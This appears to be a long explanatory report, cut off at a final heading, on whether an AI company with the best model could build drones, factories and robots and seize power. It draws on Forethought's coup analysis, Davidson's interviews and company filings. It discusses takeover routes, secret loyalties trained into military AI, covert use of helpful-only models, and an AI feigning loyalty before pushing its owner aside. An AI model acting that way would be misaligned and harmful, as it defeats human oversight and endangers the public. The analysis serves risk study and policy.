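# Whether a frontier AI company could convert model superiority into physical military power

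## What would it take to turn a better AI model into armed force?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, direct experiments and work through engineering problems. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind) and SpaceX (through xAI). Weapons design is largely engineering, so one of these firms could develop a model that designs weapons better than any army or arms manufacturer can. The firm would still have few factories, no soldiers and no legal right to use force. Researchers and some of the companies' executives disagree about how much these limits would hold it back.

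A company has *model superiority* while its best model is clearly more capable than any that rivals or governments can use. Outsiders may not know about the lead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the Oxford research group Forethought on how a small group might use AI to seize a country, notes that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. *Physical military power* means weapons and forces that can destroy, seize or hold things in the world. The term excludes hacking and mass persuasion. A *first mover* is the actor that gains a usable military advantage before others can match or block it.

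A company with a better AI model may still not be the first to field a new weapon. If its lead lasts eighteen months and fielding the weapon takes two years, rivals will by then have equally good models, and perhaps the same weapon. Much therefore depends on the steps needed to get from the model to a working force, and on how much a better model can speed them up.

### From a design to a force

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published in 2024 as chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei applied an idea from economics to intelligence. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots are of little use once the planes run out. Amodei suggested asking in the same way how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The limits he listed include the pace of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, the laws of physics, and human constraints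 such as legislation and habit. Arming a force runs into nearly all of them. Economists use the term "complementary assets" for what an inventor needs besides the invention, such as factories, suppliers, customers and permits.

Suppose a company's model has produced the world's best design for a small attack drone, and the company wants 100,000 of them in use. These are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target using the drone's camera. Each explodes when it hits, so it can attack only once. 100,000 would be an enormous private arsenal, although the two sides in the war in Ukraine build many millions a year. The notes to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, suggest that perhaps 10,000 obedient military drones could be enough to seize power.

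The company would have to get through five steps:

| Step | What the company must obtain | Who has it now | What a better model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawings, flight software, data on jamming and targets | The company, except for battlefield data, which armies hold | Most of the work |
| Prototype and test | A flying range, live explosives, test pilots | Mainly governments | Fewer failed versions |
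| Materials and components | Motors, batteries, chips, sensors, warheads, arming devices | Specialist suppliers, many of them Chinese, and munitions makers | Ways to design around scarce parts |
| Production in quantity | Factories, machines, workers or robots | Drone makers and other manufacturers | Better production lines, fewer faults |
| Fielding | Pilots or autonomy, radio links, repair, bases, command | Armed forces | Autonomy in place of some of the pilots |

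The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, mostly one-way attack drones. It runs competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the entries and the best makers win orders.

Model superiority matters most in design, which is mostly thinking. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects research by powerful AI to make one country's drones far superior to another's in agility, resistance to jamming and speed of manufacture. But a model cannot deduce which radio frequencies an enemy jammed last week. Armies at war collect such data, and the company would have to get it from one of them or design its weapons without it.

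Physical work limits how fast testing can go. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that operators in the second Gauntlet flew 1,858 sorties with 23 designs from 19 companies. All 11 designs tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. In the first Gauntlet, earlier the same year, only 24 per cent of drones had reached 10 kilometres. The two figures cover different sets of drones, so the comparison is loose, but small drones evidently improve fast when makers build, fly and fix them. A better model would shorten the fixing and might cut the number of rounds, but somebody would still have to fly the drones.

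A company also needs somewhere to fly its drones. The first two Gauntlets took place on Army posts, Fort Benning in Georgia and Fort Carson in Colorado. *'Game of Drones' highlights Edwards Air Force Base* (Kaneshiro, 2026) describes separate trials in July 2026, when drone makers again gathered at a military site. A single working prototype is not enough either. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, told entrants in the second Gauntlet to bring 120 drones.

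FPV drones are cheap, but their parts are hard to get in the United States. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) lists sensors, electric motors, batteries, computer chips, speed controllers and navigation systems among the parts that American makers struggle to find. Ukraine and Russia get theirs from Chinese mass producers, but US law bars the American military from using that source. That law applies to military purchases, so a company building drones for itself might try to order from China. Its force would then depend on a foreign supplier and on customs officers letting tens of thousands of drone motors through.

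The drone also needs a warhead, and an electronic safe-and-arm device to keep the warhead from going off too early. *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) quotes a warhead maker as saying that an attack drone without a warhead is "just a flying object". Officials compared warheads from 17 vendors and picked five winners. One was Northrop Grumman, an established arms manufacturer that says it has put more than $2 billion over several years into the technology and factories for such work. Another was Bravo Ordnance, a Texas firm that started in 2025 with $3.5 million of venture capital and advertises custom warheads in two weeks or less. Bravo's selection shows that a well-funded newcomer can enter the munitions trade, at least when the Pentagon is looking for suppliers.

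Money would be a minor obstacle to producing drones in large numbers. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a plan in which the price falls from $5,000 to $2,300 a drone as orders grow. At those prices, 100,000 drones would cost between $230 million and $500 million. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, and $500 million is less than half of one per cent of that. But those prices depend on a drone industry that already exists.

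That industry consists of many small makers. Roblin reports that the first Gauntlet's winners each received orders for between 1,500 and 3,000 drones. The company in the example would need more than thirty times as many drones as the largest of those orders. By late August 2026 the winners had together delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order and were behind schedule. A better model could lay out a factory, program its machines and find the cause of a fault, but it could not make up for a shortage of motors.

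### Fielding, and the right to do it

Fielding means giving a weapon to a force that can operate, supply, repair and command it. This step is easy to overlook because armies already have most of what it requires. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon had begun accepting the new drones and wanted every squad to have them within the year. Those squads already belong to an organisation with trucks, radios, ammunition stores, mechanics, a training system and officers who can order an attack. A company with only a warehouse must find somewhere lawful to keep 100,000 explosive charges, replace batteries as they age, set up radio links that work under jamming, and settle who decides when to launch.

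The company would also need pilots, unless the drones fly themselves. One pilot can fly many one-way drones in turn, so the company would not need 100,000 pilots, but a large attack in one afternoon would still take a great many. Of all the parts of fielding drones, a better model helps most with piloting. Amodei imagines swarms of millions of drones, each with capable AI on board and all coordinated by a still more capable AI, and fears that a handful of people could command such an army without anyone else's cooperation. Nobody has such a swarm today. Autonomous drones would also still need to be charged, stored and repaired by people, or by robots that the company would also have to obtain.

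Every step needs legal permission. In the United States, a weapons manufacturer must register with the State Department, an explosives manufacturer needs a federal licence, and nobody may fly an armed drone without authorisation from the aviation regulator. A Pentagon contractor deals with a government that wants its product, but a company arming itself would need permission to build a rival force from the government of the country where it has its headquarters, data centres and staff. Even with licences to make drones, it would have no right to attack anyone with them. Amodei thinks AI companies mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". He writes that much of what they would need to build for an AI-run autocracy would be illegal for them or at least extremely suspicious.

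Amodei argues that limits like these constrain intelligence heavily at first, but that it can gradually be used to work around them, though never around the laws of physics. A shortage of motors holds up a drone maker this year, but over a longer period a very capable model might design a motor that uses more common materials, then the machines to make it, then the robots to run those machines. People who expect that to happen quickly think the lower rows of the table will become work the model can do. Others expect mines, factories and permits to keep limiting the pace. Much of the disagreement about what an AI company could do is about whether this can happen before the company loses its lead.

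### Three routes

The company could try to build its forces alone, which Davidson calls self-built hard power. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a group building up its own armed forces and broad economic power until it can overthrow the existing regime. The company would have to make or buy everything in the table, and its host government would have to fail to notice, fail to act in time, or consent. Forethought's researchers accept that building a significant force is currently slow and visible, and that a government would shut down a private army long before it became a threat. They think AI could change this once machines handle both design and manufacture.

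The company could instead work with a government and industrial firms. It would supply the drone's design, or the model that keeps improving it. Existing manufacturers would build the airframes and warheads, and an army would field the drones. Most of what this requires already exists, because the Pentagon is buying drones from such manufacturers. The company would gain revenue and probably influence, but the army would control the drones.

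A company might also gain control of forces that others build. If an army's drones ran on software written by the company's models, the company could have hidden a *secret loyalty* in it, meaning a trained-in disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve the user. It could also try to hack the drones. But it could take over only what a state had already automated and put into service, and even that might be very difficult. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson says he does not expect a general-purpose model to control military drones directly. He expects hundreds of specialised systems interacting in complicated ways, and he is unsure whether anyone could make them all secretly loyal to the same person or group.

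### Where the danger would lie

If a company can arm itself alone, companies could seize power themselves, and governments should watch their factories and purchases. If a company can succeed only through a government, a president or general with a cooperative supplier may be the greater worry. If a company can take control of other people's forces, the danger would lie in routine-looking contracts and software updates between the company and the government.

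Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the actors he fears might misuse AI to take or hold power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with strong AI, and undemocratic states that host large data centres, in that order. He runs an AI company and admits that naming companies is awkward for him. Davidson argues that a company has first use of its best models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily to get the same access. But he thinks the company would have to hide what it was doing, perhaps for years, while a president could openly demand loyal military AI and claim a legitimate reason for it.

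The proposed remedies also differ. Amodei suggests that companies might publicly commit not to build or stockpile military hardware privately. That would matter a great deal if companies could arm themselves, but it would do little about hidden loyalties in the army's own drones. Forethought recommends that militaries guard against hidden loyalties by developing their AI with several independent suppliers, which would not stop a company from making weapons in a private factory. Segal describes the leading AI companies as indispensable partners for states and as geopolitical powers in their own right. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, he considers it unsettled whether the firms or the state should govern AI.

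## Why do some researchers think a company could build its own forces?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case in their report for Forethought. Most of the ways they describe to stage a coup with military AI can work only after a state has automated its own forces. In what the report calls a "rapid, secret build-out", a small group with far better AI than anyone else designs and manufactures its own weapons, so it doesn't need the state to have done this.

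The argument is about future AI. Davidson and his co-authors assume systems that surpass the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers and manual labourers. In April 2025 they wrote that this would take abilities far beyond those of the time. Their case comes down to six premises, some much better supported than others:

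| Premise | Standing at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research turns a lead of months into a large gap in ability | Extrapolated: AI does a growing share of the research, but people still direct it |
| The leader's AI does more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade | Conjectured |
| Machines replace the staff who might refuse or report | Extrapolated for research, conjectured for whole weapons factories |
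| Revenue and investment pay for factories and general-purpose robots | Observed for investment, extrapolated for revenue, conjectured for the robots |
| The company converts this civilian industry to weapons when someone challenges it | Observed in wartime under government direction, conjectured for a company acting alone |
| A small force is enough | Observed for soldiers of a national army, conjectured for a company's drones |

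### From a lead of months to a large gap

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in "Could a company overpower nations?", a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She begins by noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years. A lead of a few months matters little while progress is steady, but if AI enormously speeds up AI research, the leader would make far more progress in that time. Cotra sees a good chance that a company slightly ahead at that point would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

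In a footnote to the Forethought report, Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates. If that happened, a company four months ahead would lead by roughly the gap between GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to keep a page of text coherent, and ChatGPT.

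The report's footnotes also list reasons to expect smaller leads. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so groups with less money can often match a leading model one or two years later. Others may steal models, and growing profits may draw more companies in. Davidson and his co-authors think the reasons to expect larger leads are stronger. The cost of building a leading model grows about two and a half times a year, which drives smaller firms out. A leader could also prolong a temporary lead by buying more chips, lobbying for limits on its competitors or sabotaging their training runs.

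Cotra then says the leading company might sell its AI, in which case the police and the army would come to depend on one supplier. Or it might keep its best AI internal and not sell it even to the government. She finds it plausible that a company with sole use of so much superintelligent labour could quickly develop advanced weapons that threaten the US military. She repeats that this depends on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. She does not explain how the company would make the weapons, so her argument is incomplete without something like Davidson's account of factories.

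Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, objected that everyone else will have good AI too, so politicians and rival companies could ask last year's model how to protect themselves. Davidson replied that if companies release models six or twelve months late during a period of very rapid progress, the public's version could be hopelessly behind. This reply again assumes a large lead, and it fails without one. Davidson also said that people often fail to use the AI they have. For example, a politician might ignore a model's warning because the danger sounds hypothetical. This argument is weaker for armed forces, because looking for hypothetical dangers is a large part of their job.

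### Weapons research without the researchers

With a large enough lead, the company could use its AI for weapons research. The claim that it would outdo a decade of the world's research in months is based on a count of workers. Forethought's researchers estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as good as a human expert. Each copy can work 8,760 hours a year, while the average American works about 1,800, so one copy does the work of nearly five people. That would give the company the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers and developers, and only some of them work on weapons.

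The range is wide because nobody knows how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and the estimate allows for 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If, for illustration, a tenth of the world's researchers, or 2 million people, work on weapons, the company would need 40 million workers of the same quality to do ten years of their work in six months. The top of the range is more than a thousand times that figure, but the bottom is only an eighth of it. Davidson and his co-authors think superior skill could raise the AI workers' output tenfold or more, which would make up the shortfall at the bottom of the range.

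But these figures all measure thinking. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never sleeps can do a month of human thinking in a day, but it does not speed up a test flight. Better simulations could replace some tests, but because the others would still have to be run, a thousand times as many designers would not finish a thousand times sooner. The company could plausibly have more and better designs than everyone else put together, but that alone would not show that it had a decade's worth of working weapons.

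The company would also need an AI that wouldn't refuse the work. Companies train the models they sell to refuse some dangerous requests, but they also keep "helpful-only" versions, which follow any instruction. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that, as he understood it, staff at leading companies could get access to one fairly easily. He thinks companies should block their own employees, as well as customers, from using AI to design weapons, unless a government contract makes it legitimate. Otherwise, he warns, a leader could secretly divert 1 per cent of the company's computing to planning a seizure of power, and have the equivalent of a million capable people working on it.

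### Nobody left to object

Hundreds of people now help build a leading model, and any of them might notice a strange project and report it. An ordinary weapons programme would employ many more. The Forethought report argues that AI and robots could replace nearly all of these people, leaving a few executives giving orders to machines. Dictators have always needed willing soldiers, officials and workers, but a company with an automated workforce would need far fewer.

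Wiblin suggested that conspirators would still fear whistleblowers. Davidson replied that conspiracies often grow by small steps, each committing the members a little further. He cited Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. A fair number of people must have cooperated in this plainly illegal scheme. But outside researchers still exposed the fraud by measuring emissions on the road. Wiblin added that conspirators could have an AI model watch them all for signs of betrayal, and Davidson thought that AI might make lie detection possible.

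Davidson's other answer was that one person could act entirely alone. This is more plausible for planting hidden loyalties in software than for building a private arsenal. A lone executive could conceivably tamper with a model without telling anyone, but to build weapons he would need others to sell and deliver motors and explosives until his own machines could make everything from raw materials.

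The machines would also have to be truly obedient. Wiblin suggested that AI might seize power for itself before any human could use it to do so. Davidson answered that the two dangers could combine, since an AI with its own aims might pretend to be loyal, help its owner take power, and later push the owner aside. This risk seems especially high with self-built forces, because AI would control the weapons and the company would have no human soldiers to turn to if the AI disobeyed.

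### An industrial giant first

The money for this would come from ordinary business. About half of the world's output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI surpasses people at most tasks, Forethought's researchers expect that a similar share might pay for AI instead. They accept that revenue would start much lower, because firms take time to adopt new technology, but expect investors to put up money in advance. For physical work, they cite a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once production grows. The estimate assumes robots far more capable than those of 2025. How quickly robots could build more robots, the so-called industrial explosion, is a separate question.

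In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson described two ways a company could use AI to build military power. In the secret version, AI improves so fast that it takes the world by surprise. The company expands into industrial robots and opens a few factories. The factories also secretly make large numbers of tiny military drones, and no humans work there who could reveal this.

The other version is slower and mostly public. The company invests in materials science, construction, energy, electronics and robotics, and over a long period rebuilds much of the country's industry. It might do this under one name or through subsidiaries whose common owner is hard to spot. Everyone welcomes the growth. Eventually the company has so much industry that it could switch to making weapons within a few months. Davidson thinks the threat alone might be enough, if people understood that the company could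 carry it out.

In the Forethought report's scenario, a chief executive commands a workforce of robots, and his company becomes an industrial giant before it makes weapons in quantity. It converts its civilian factories to weapons production only when someone challenges it. The company uses the money its model earns to pay for factories and robots, and by the time of the confrontation it owns most of the complementary assets that AI companies lack today. Davidson and his co-authors therefore do not claim that a better model is enough by itself.

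A few hidden factories would be easier to build than a national industry, but their weapons would have to be astonishingly good to make up for their small numbers. On AXRP, Davidson discussed a head of state who uses a few automated factories to make nanobots or "just amazing drones" outside the regular army. He said this works if one accepts the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence, and that it depends much more on AI's brilliance than taking over an army's existing robots does. The same applies to a company's secret factories. With a national industry, a company could rely on more ordinary weapons, but this would take longer, and the company would have to stay ahead throughout.

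Wiblin asked whether people would see the danger coming and prevent it. Davidson expects the signs to be ambiguous. The company could say that "these are just general purpose robots", and nobody would be sure how easily they could be adapted for fighting or whether the law covered them. Wiblin added that such a company would probably be a military contractor, which would give it a respectable reason to own the equipment. Davidson also noted that if the army is slow to adopt new weapons because it fears a coup, a private manufacturer would have a weaker army to overcome. The Forethought report recommends that officials judge factories by what the machinery could produce, regardless of its stated purpose.

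Davidson imagines how even a businessman in a settled democracy might come to want this. Already powerful, he keeps looking for ways to gain more power and achieve more, with no coup in mind at first. Much later, perhaps when he is convinced that the government is doing great harm, an AI adviser tells him that there is a nearly foolproof plan for one. This account is psychologically believable, and it fits the industrial scenario well because people can build robot factories without bad intentions.

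But the last step is harder for a company that never meant to fight, because it will have no warheads, safe-and-arm devices or range-tested weapons. It would have to obtain all of these in the few months of conversion, while already in open conflict with its government. If it had prepared them beforehand, it would have been breaking the law for some time, and outsiders could have found definite evidence. The scenario is most convincing under either of two guesses about technology that does not exist: that the company's robots could do serious harm without munitions, or that its AI could develop warheads very quickly from materials already in its factories.

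### How small a force could be

Davidson suggests that 10,000 drones might be enough, assuming the company never has to defeat the army. It would seize a few symbolic places, arrest or frighten key people, and stop other units from stepping in. A footnote in the Forethought report lists coups carried out by small groups: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 removed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

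On AXRP, Davidson explained such results with a theory from political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight their own comrades, so each tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore mainly need to make every unit believe that the others have already accepted the coup. They capture the radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and rely on nobody daring to contradict them. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers cannot safely find out that they agree. Davidson accepts that the tactic fails if the majority know they agree.

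This evidence is weaker when applied to a company, because in Gabon, Dahomey and Ghana the plotters were members of the national army. Other soldiers could believe that their own commanders were behind the coup, and had friends and colleagues on the other side. If a company attacked with a swarm of drones, officers would know at once that the attackers were outsiders, and might well assume that their colleagues would resist. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, made a similar point about mercenaries, saying that a small hired force may struggle to convince everyone that the regular troops are on its side. A company could try to get round this by winning over some generals or faking their messages, but then it would no longer be relying only on forces it had built.

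As far as Davidson knows, arms manufacturers have never used their own products to stage a coup. He gives two reasons: their weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and committed to the rule of law, and no single manufacturer supplies everything, so several would have to conspire. He argues that autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and that a company whose AI designed all of an army's weapons would not need other manufacturers. Of the two obstacles, only the need for soldiers applies to a company that builds a separate force, and Davidson is right that autonomous weapons would remove it.

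After taking the capital, the company would have to hold the country. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if somebody staged a coup in the United States today, the public would refuse to accept it and the country would stop functioning. Human soldiers are also very reluctant to fire on crowds. Obedient machines would do it, and with enough robots and AI the new rulers could replace workers who went on strike. This is another reason the industrial version is stronger, since a secret arsenal might capture some buildings but could not run the power stations.

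Davidson finds possible intervention by other countries one of the less convincing objections, because foreign governments usually respond to coups with sanctions and rarely restore the old order, even in weak states. In one of the report's own examples, though, French troops put M'Ba back in office within days. No foreign power could easily do that in the United States, especially once the plotters controlled its nuclear weapons. But a company with drones would not control those weapons at first, and the people who did would be among its opponents.

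Wiblin also told Davidson that much of this sounded like a science-fiction film. Davidson replied that new technology has repeatedly shifted power between groups, and that plotters attempted about 400 coups in the second half of the twentieth century and more than 200 succeeded. Those figures show that people seize power when they can, but not that outsiders can do it with their own weapons. For that Davidson offers the atomic bomb and the longbow, but states used those weapons against other states. He says he knows of no private group that developed a new technology and then used it to take over a country, and on AXRP he called corporate coups more speculative because they lack precedent.

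### How much depends on the lead

The conclusion depends most on the first premise, that one company gains a very large lead in AI and keeps it. If its rivals and the government have models nearly as good, they can design equally good weapons and countermeasures, and the government already has an army, a budget and the right to search buildings. Revenue would also be split among several companies, so no single one would dominate industry. A sufficiently superior AI might find ways around slow testing, scarce parts and suspicious officials, so a large lead makes each later step of the argument easier, though it doesn't guarantee any of them. How long the lead must last depends on how fast the company can build, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

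Davidson thinks that such a seizure of power will probably not happen. When 80,000 Hours asked him for the best reasons not to worry, he said that power is widely spread today, that people can foresee the danger, and that nearly everyone, including most employees of the AI companies, has an interest in preventing it. He declined to give a probability because any figure would be made up, but he would not confidently put the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the United States below 1 per cent. Wiblin would put it a fair bit higher. Both were talking about every route to power, including coups by presidents and generals, so neither has given odds for a company that arms itself.

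Cotra's remedies in Planned Obsolescence mainly target a company's lead over its rivals. She considers keeping several companies level, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking both. The first rule seems hard to reconcile with the Forethought report, which recommends against sharing military abilities widely and would have several government bodies oversee them instead. If anyone could buy access to the company's best model for designing weapons, the company would lose its advantage, but so many others would gain the same ability that the public might be no safer.

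## What do AI companies own today, and what do they buy from others?

At the end of 2026, no AI company was close to being the industrial giant that Davidson imagines. AI companies' physical assets are mostly computing power, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of theirs. SpaceX is the exception, because it makes rockets and satellites as well as AI models.

| Company | Data centres | AI chips | Robots, vehicles and aircraft |
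|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rents nearly all | Uses Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's | None |
| OpenAI | Rents nearly all | Mostly uses other firms'; has designed one with Broadcom | A humanoid robot in development |
| Google | Owns most | Designs its own, also buys Nvidia's | Robot software; sister companies run driverless taxis and delivery drones |
| Meta | Owns most, leases some | Designs a few, buys most | Research on humanoids |
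| SpaceX | Owns Colossus and Colossus II | Buys Nvidia's; plans a chip plant with Tesla | Rockets, spacecraft and about 9,600 satellites |

### Anthropic and OpenAI as tenants

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment. For comparison, 100,000 small attack drones might cost slightly more. By the end of June, it had also signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had yet to begin. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) takes both figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's total commitments at $542 billion or more, although some of the measures in the prospectus overlap.

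Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX supply Anthropic with computing power. Under a newer arrangement called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and puts them in dedicated buildings, while outside firms find the land and electricity and run the sites. The first site opened in 2026. GIC, a Singaporean state investor, and funds managed by the Australian group Macquarie will jointly own more sites, and Anthropic will be the main tenant. Some electricity contracts run for 20 years. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel.

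Several of these suppliers compete with Anthropic. Forlini reports that the company warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first. Its position with SpaceX looks weaker still. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed that June, either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Later deals brought the possible total to $120.5 billion. These are ordinary commercial terms, but they would be dangerous for a company trying to defy its government, because its suppliers could shut down the model that was designing its weapons.

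OpenAI has also pivoted from building data centres to renting them, according to Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that the company leased the campus in August from SB Energy, a firm backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Ten gigawatts is about what ten large nuclear reactors produce. In November OpenAI took another 457 megawatts for six years from TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD's chips, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*.

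OpenAI designed its own chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom to run models that have already been trained (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*). The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* describes negotiations to install about 300 megawatts of these chips in a data centre that OpenAI would lease rather than own.

### Google, Meta and the chips nobody makes for themselves

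Google owns most of its data centres and designs the TPU chips used in many of them. It has enough computing capacity to rent some to Anthropic. Meta also owns most of its sites, although funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80 per cent of Hyperion, a giant project in Louisiana that Meta leases. Google and Meta could therefore withstand a dispute with a landlord much better than Anthropic or OpenAI could. Both buy most of their electricity from utilities and power producers.

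But neither of them makes chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom all design processors and pay others to manufacture them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. An AI company therefore depends on a foreign manufacturer for its own product, even before it orders any drone motors. If deliveries stopped, it could keep using the chips it already had, but it would struggle to stay ahead for long.

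Google's parent, Alphabet, owns two businesses that look more relevant to weapons. Waymo runs driverless taxis, which it makes by fitting its own sensors and computers to cars bought from carmakers. Wing builds and flies small delivery drones that carry a kilogram or two, about the weight of a small attack drone's warhead. So Alphabet has engineers who know how to make drones and get permission to fly them. But Wing designs its drones to return after each flight, and it has never needed to build them in the numbers used up in a war.

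Meta has less of this kind. When it was still called Facebook, it developed a solar-powered aircraft with the wingspan of an airliner to beam internet access to remote places. It gave up building the aircraft in 2018. In 2025, it set up a team to work on humanoid robots.

Most of what these four companies own or rent would be of little direct use to an arms maker. A data centre provides a guarded building with an excellent electricity supply, but it has no machine tools. Davidson's scenario requires factories full of general-purpose robots, and the companies have only begun to work on those.

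### Software for other people's robots

Google DeepMind has gone furthest in putting its models to work in a factory. *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, an announcement from November 2026, describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. That is good for a trial, but a robot that fails once in 25 attempts still needs a person nearby. Google relies on other companies, including Apptronik in Texas, to make the robots. It owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics but sold it in 2017.

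OpenAI wants to build robot hardware as well as software. It closed its first robotics team in 2020, partly for lack of data from real robots, and started another in 2024. Its partnership with the humanoid maker Figure ended in February 2025, when Figure decided to develop its own AI. By September 2026 OpenAI was advertising 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026). The openings included jobs for gear designers, specialists in the actuators that move a robot's joints, and a supply-chain manager, which a company planning only to sell software to robot makers would be unlikely to need.

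Two months later OpenAI broke up the stand-alone robotics team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the researchers joined the main research group and the hardware staff moved to the product division. OpenAI told Shao that its general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly, so it no longer needed a separate group to develop a robot's "brain". The company still plans to build its own humanoid robot, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show publicly in 2027.

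*OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Altman considers a robot's brain harder to make than its body. If he is right, this helps the case that a company could arm itself, because a better model would solve the hardest part of robotics and the company could buy the rest. There is some evidence against him, at least for now. Huxiu notes that GPT-6 did well at coarse movements but succeeded only 10 per cent of the time at a puzzle that required precise contact and control of force. Assembling a fuse is more like the puzzle than like the coarse movements. A company that buys its robots also still depends on their makers, and Chinese firms made most of the humanoids sold in 2025.

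### SpaceX, the exception

SpaceX, the world's largest rocket business, acquired xAI, the frontier AI developer that makes the Grok models, on 2 February 2026. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, and xAI had taken over the social network X in March 2025. The combined firm sold shares to the public in June, raising $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion (Edwards, 2026, *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity*). According to the prospectus, Musk kept control of the combined firm, with about 82 per cent of the votes after the sale.

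Since 2023 SpaceX has launched more than 80 per cent of the world's mass to orbit each year. In March 2026 its Starlink network had about 9,600 satellites, roughly three quarters of active satellites that can manoeuvre. The company designs and builds its own rockets, engines, satellites and user terminals. No other AI company has comparable experience of mass-producing complicated hardware or testing it until it works.

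It also owns its main data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, which together supply about one gigawatt of computing. SpaceX told investors that it brought the first part of Colossus online in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91, while the industry takes about two years to open a new 100-megawatt site. The comparison slightly overstates the company's speed, because it put Colossus inside an existing factory building. The chips came from Nvidia and the large batteries beside them from Tesla.

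SpaceX invested $20.7 billion in 2025, counting xAI for the whole year, of which $12.7 billion went to AI and $3.8 billion to the rocket segment. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and overtook Starlink's, partly because SpaceX rents computers to others. The company with by far the most hardware therefore earns money by helping a competitor run its model. SpaceX's own model, Grok, is capable but not the leader, so in late 2026 the company with the best model is not the one with the ability to build large machines.

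SpaceX works a great deal for the American military:

- It launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions flown in 2025.
- It has built Starshield, a secure satellite network for US government customers.
- The Space Force has awarded it an agreement worth up to $4.16 billion to help develop satellites that track moving aircraft.
- In July it was negotiating to supply the Pentagon with data centre capacity.

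*Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons To Build* (Tiarsmith, 2026) puts SpaceX's defence contracts in 2026 at $8 billion. Musk co-leads a Pentagon review of future weapons. SpaceX's military work is transport, communications, sensing and computing, which help an army find and hit targets. The Pentagon and its other suppliers provide the weapons.

### Tesla's robots and the Terafab plant

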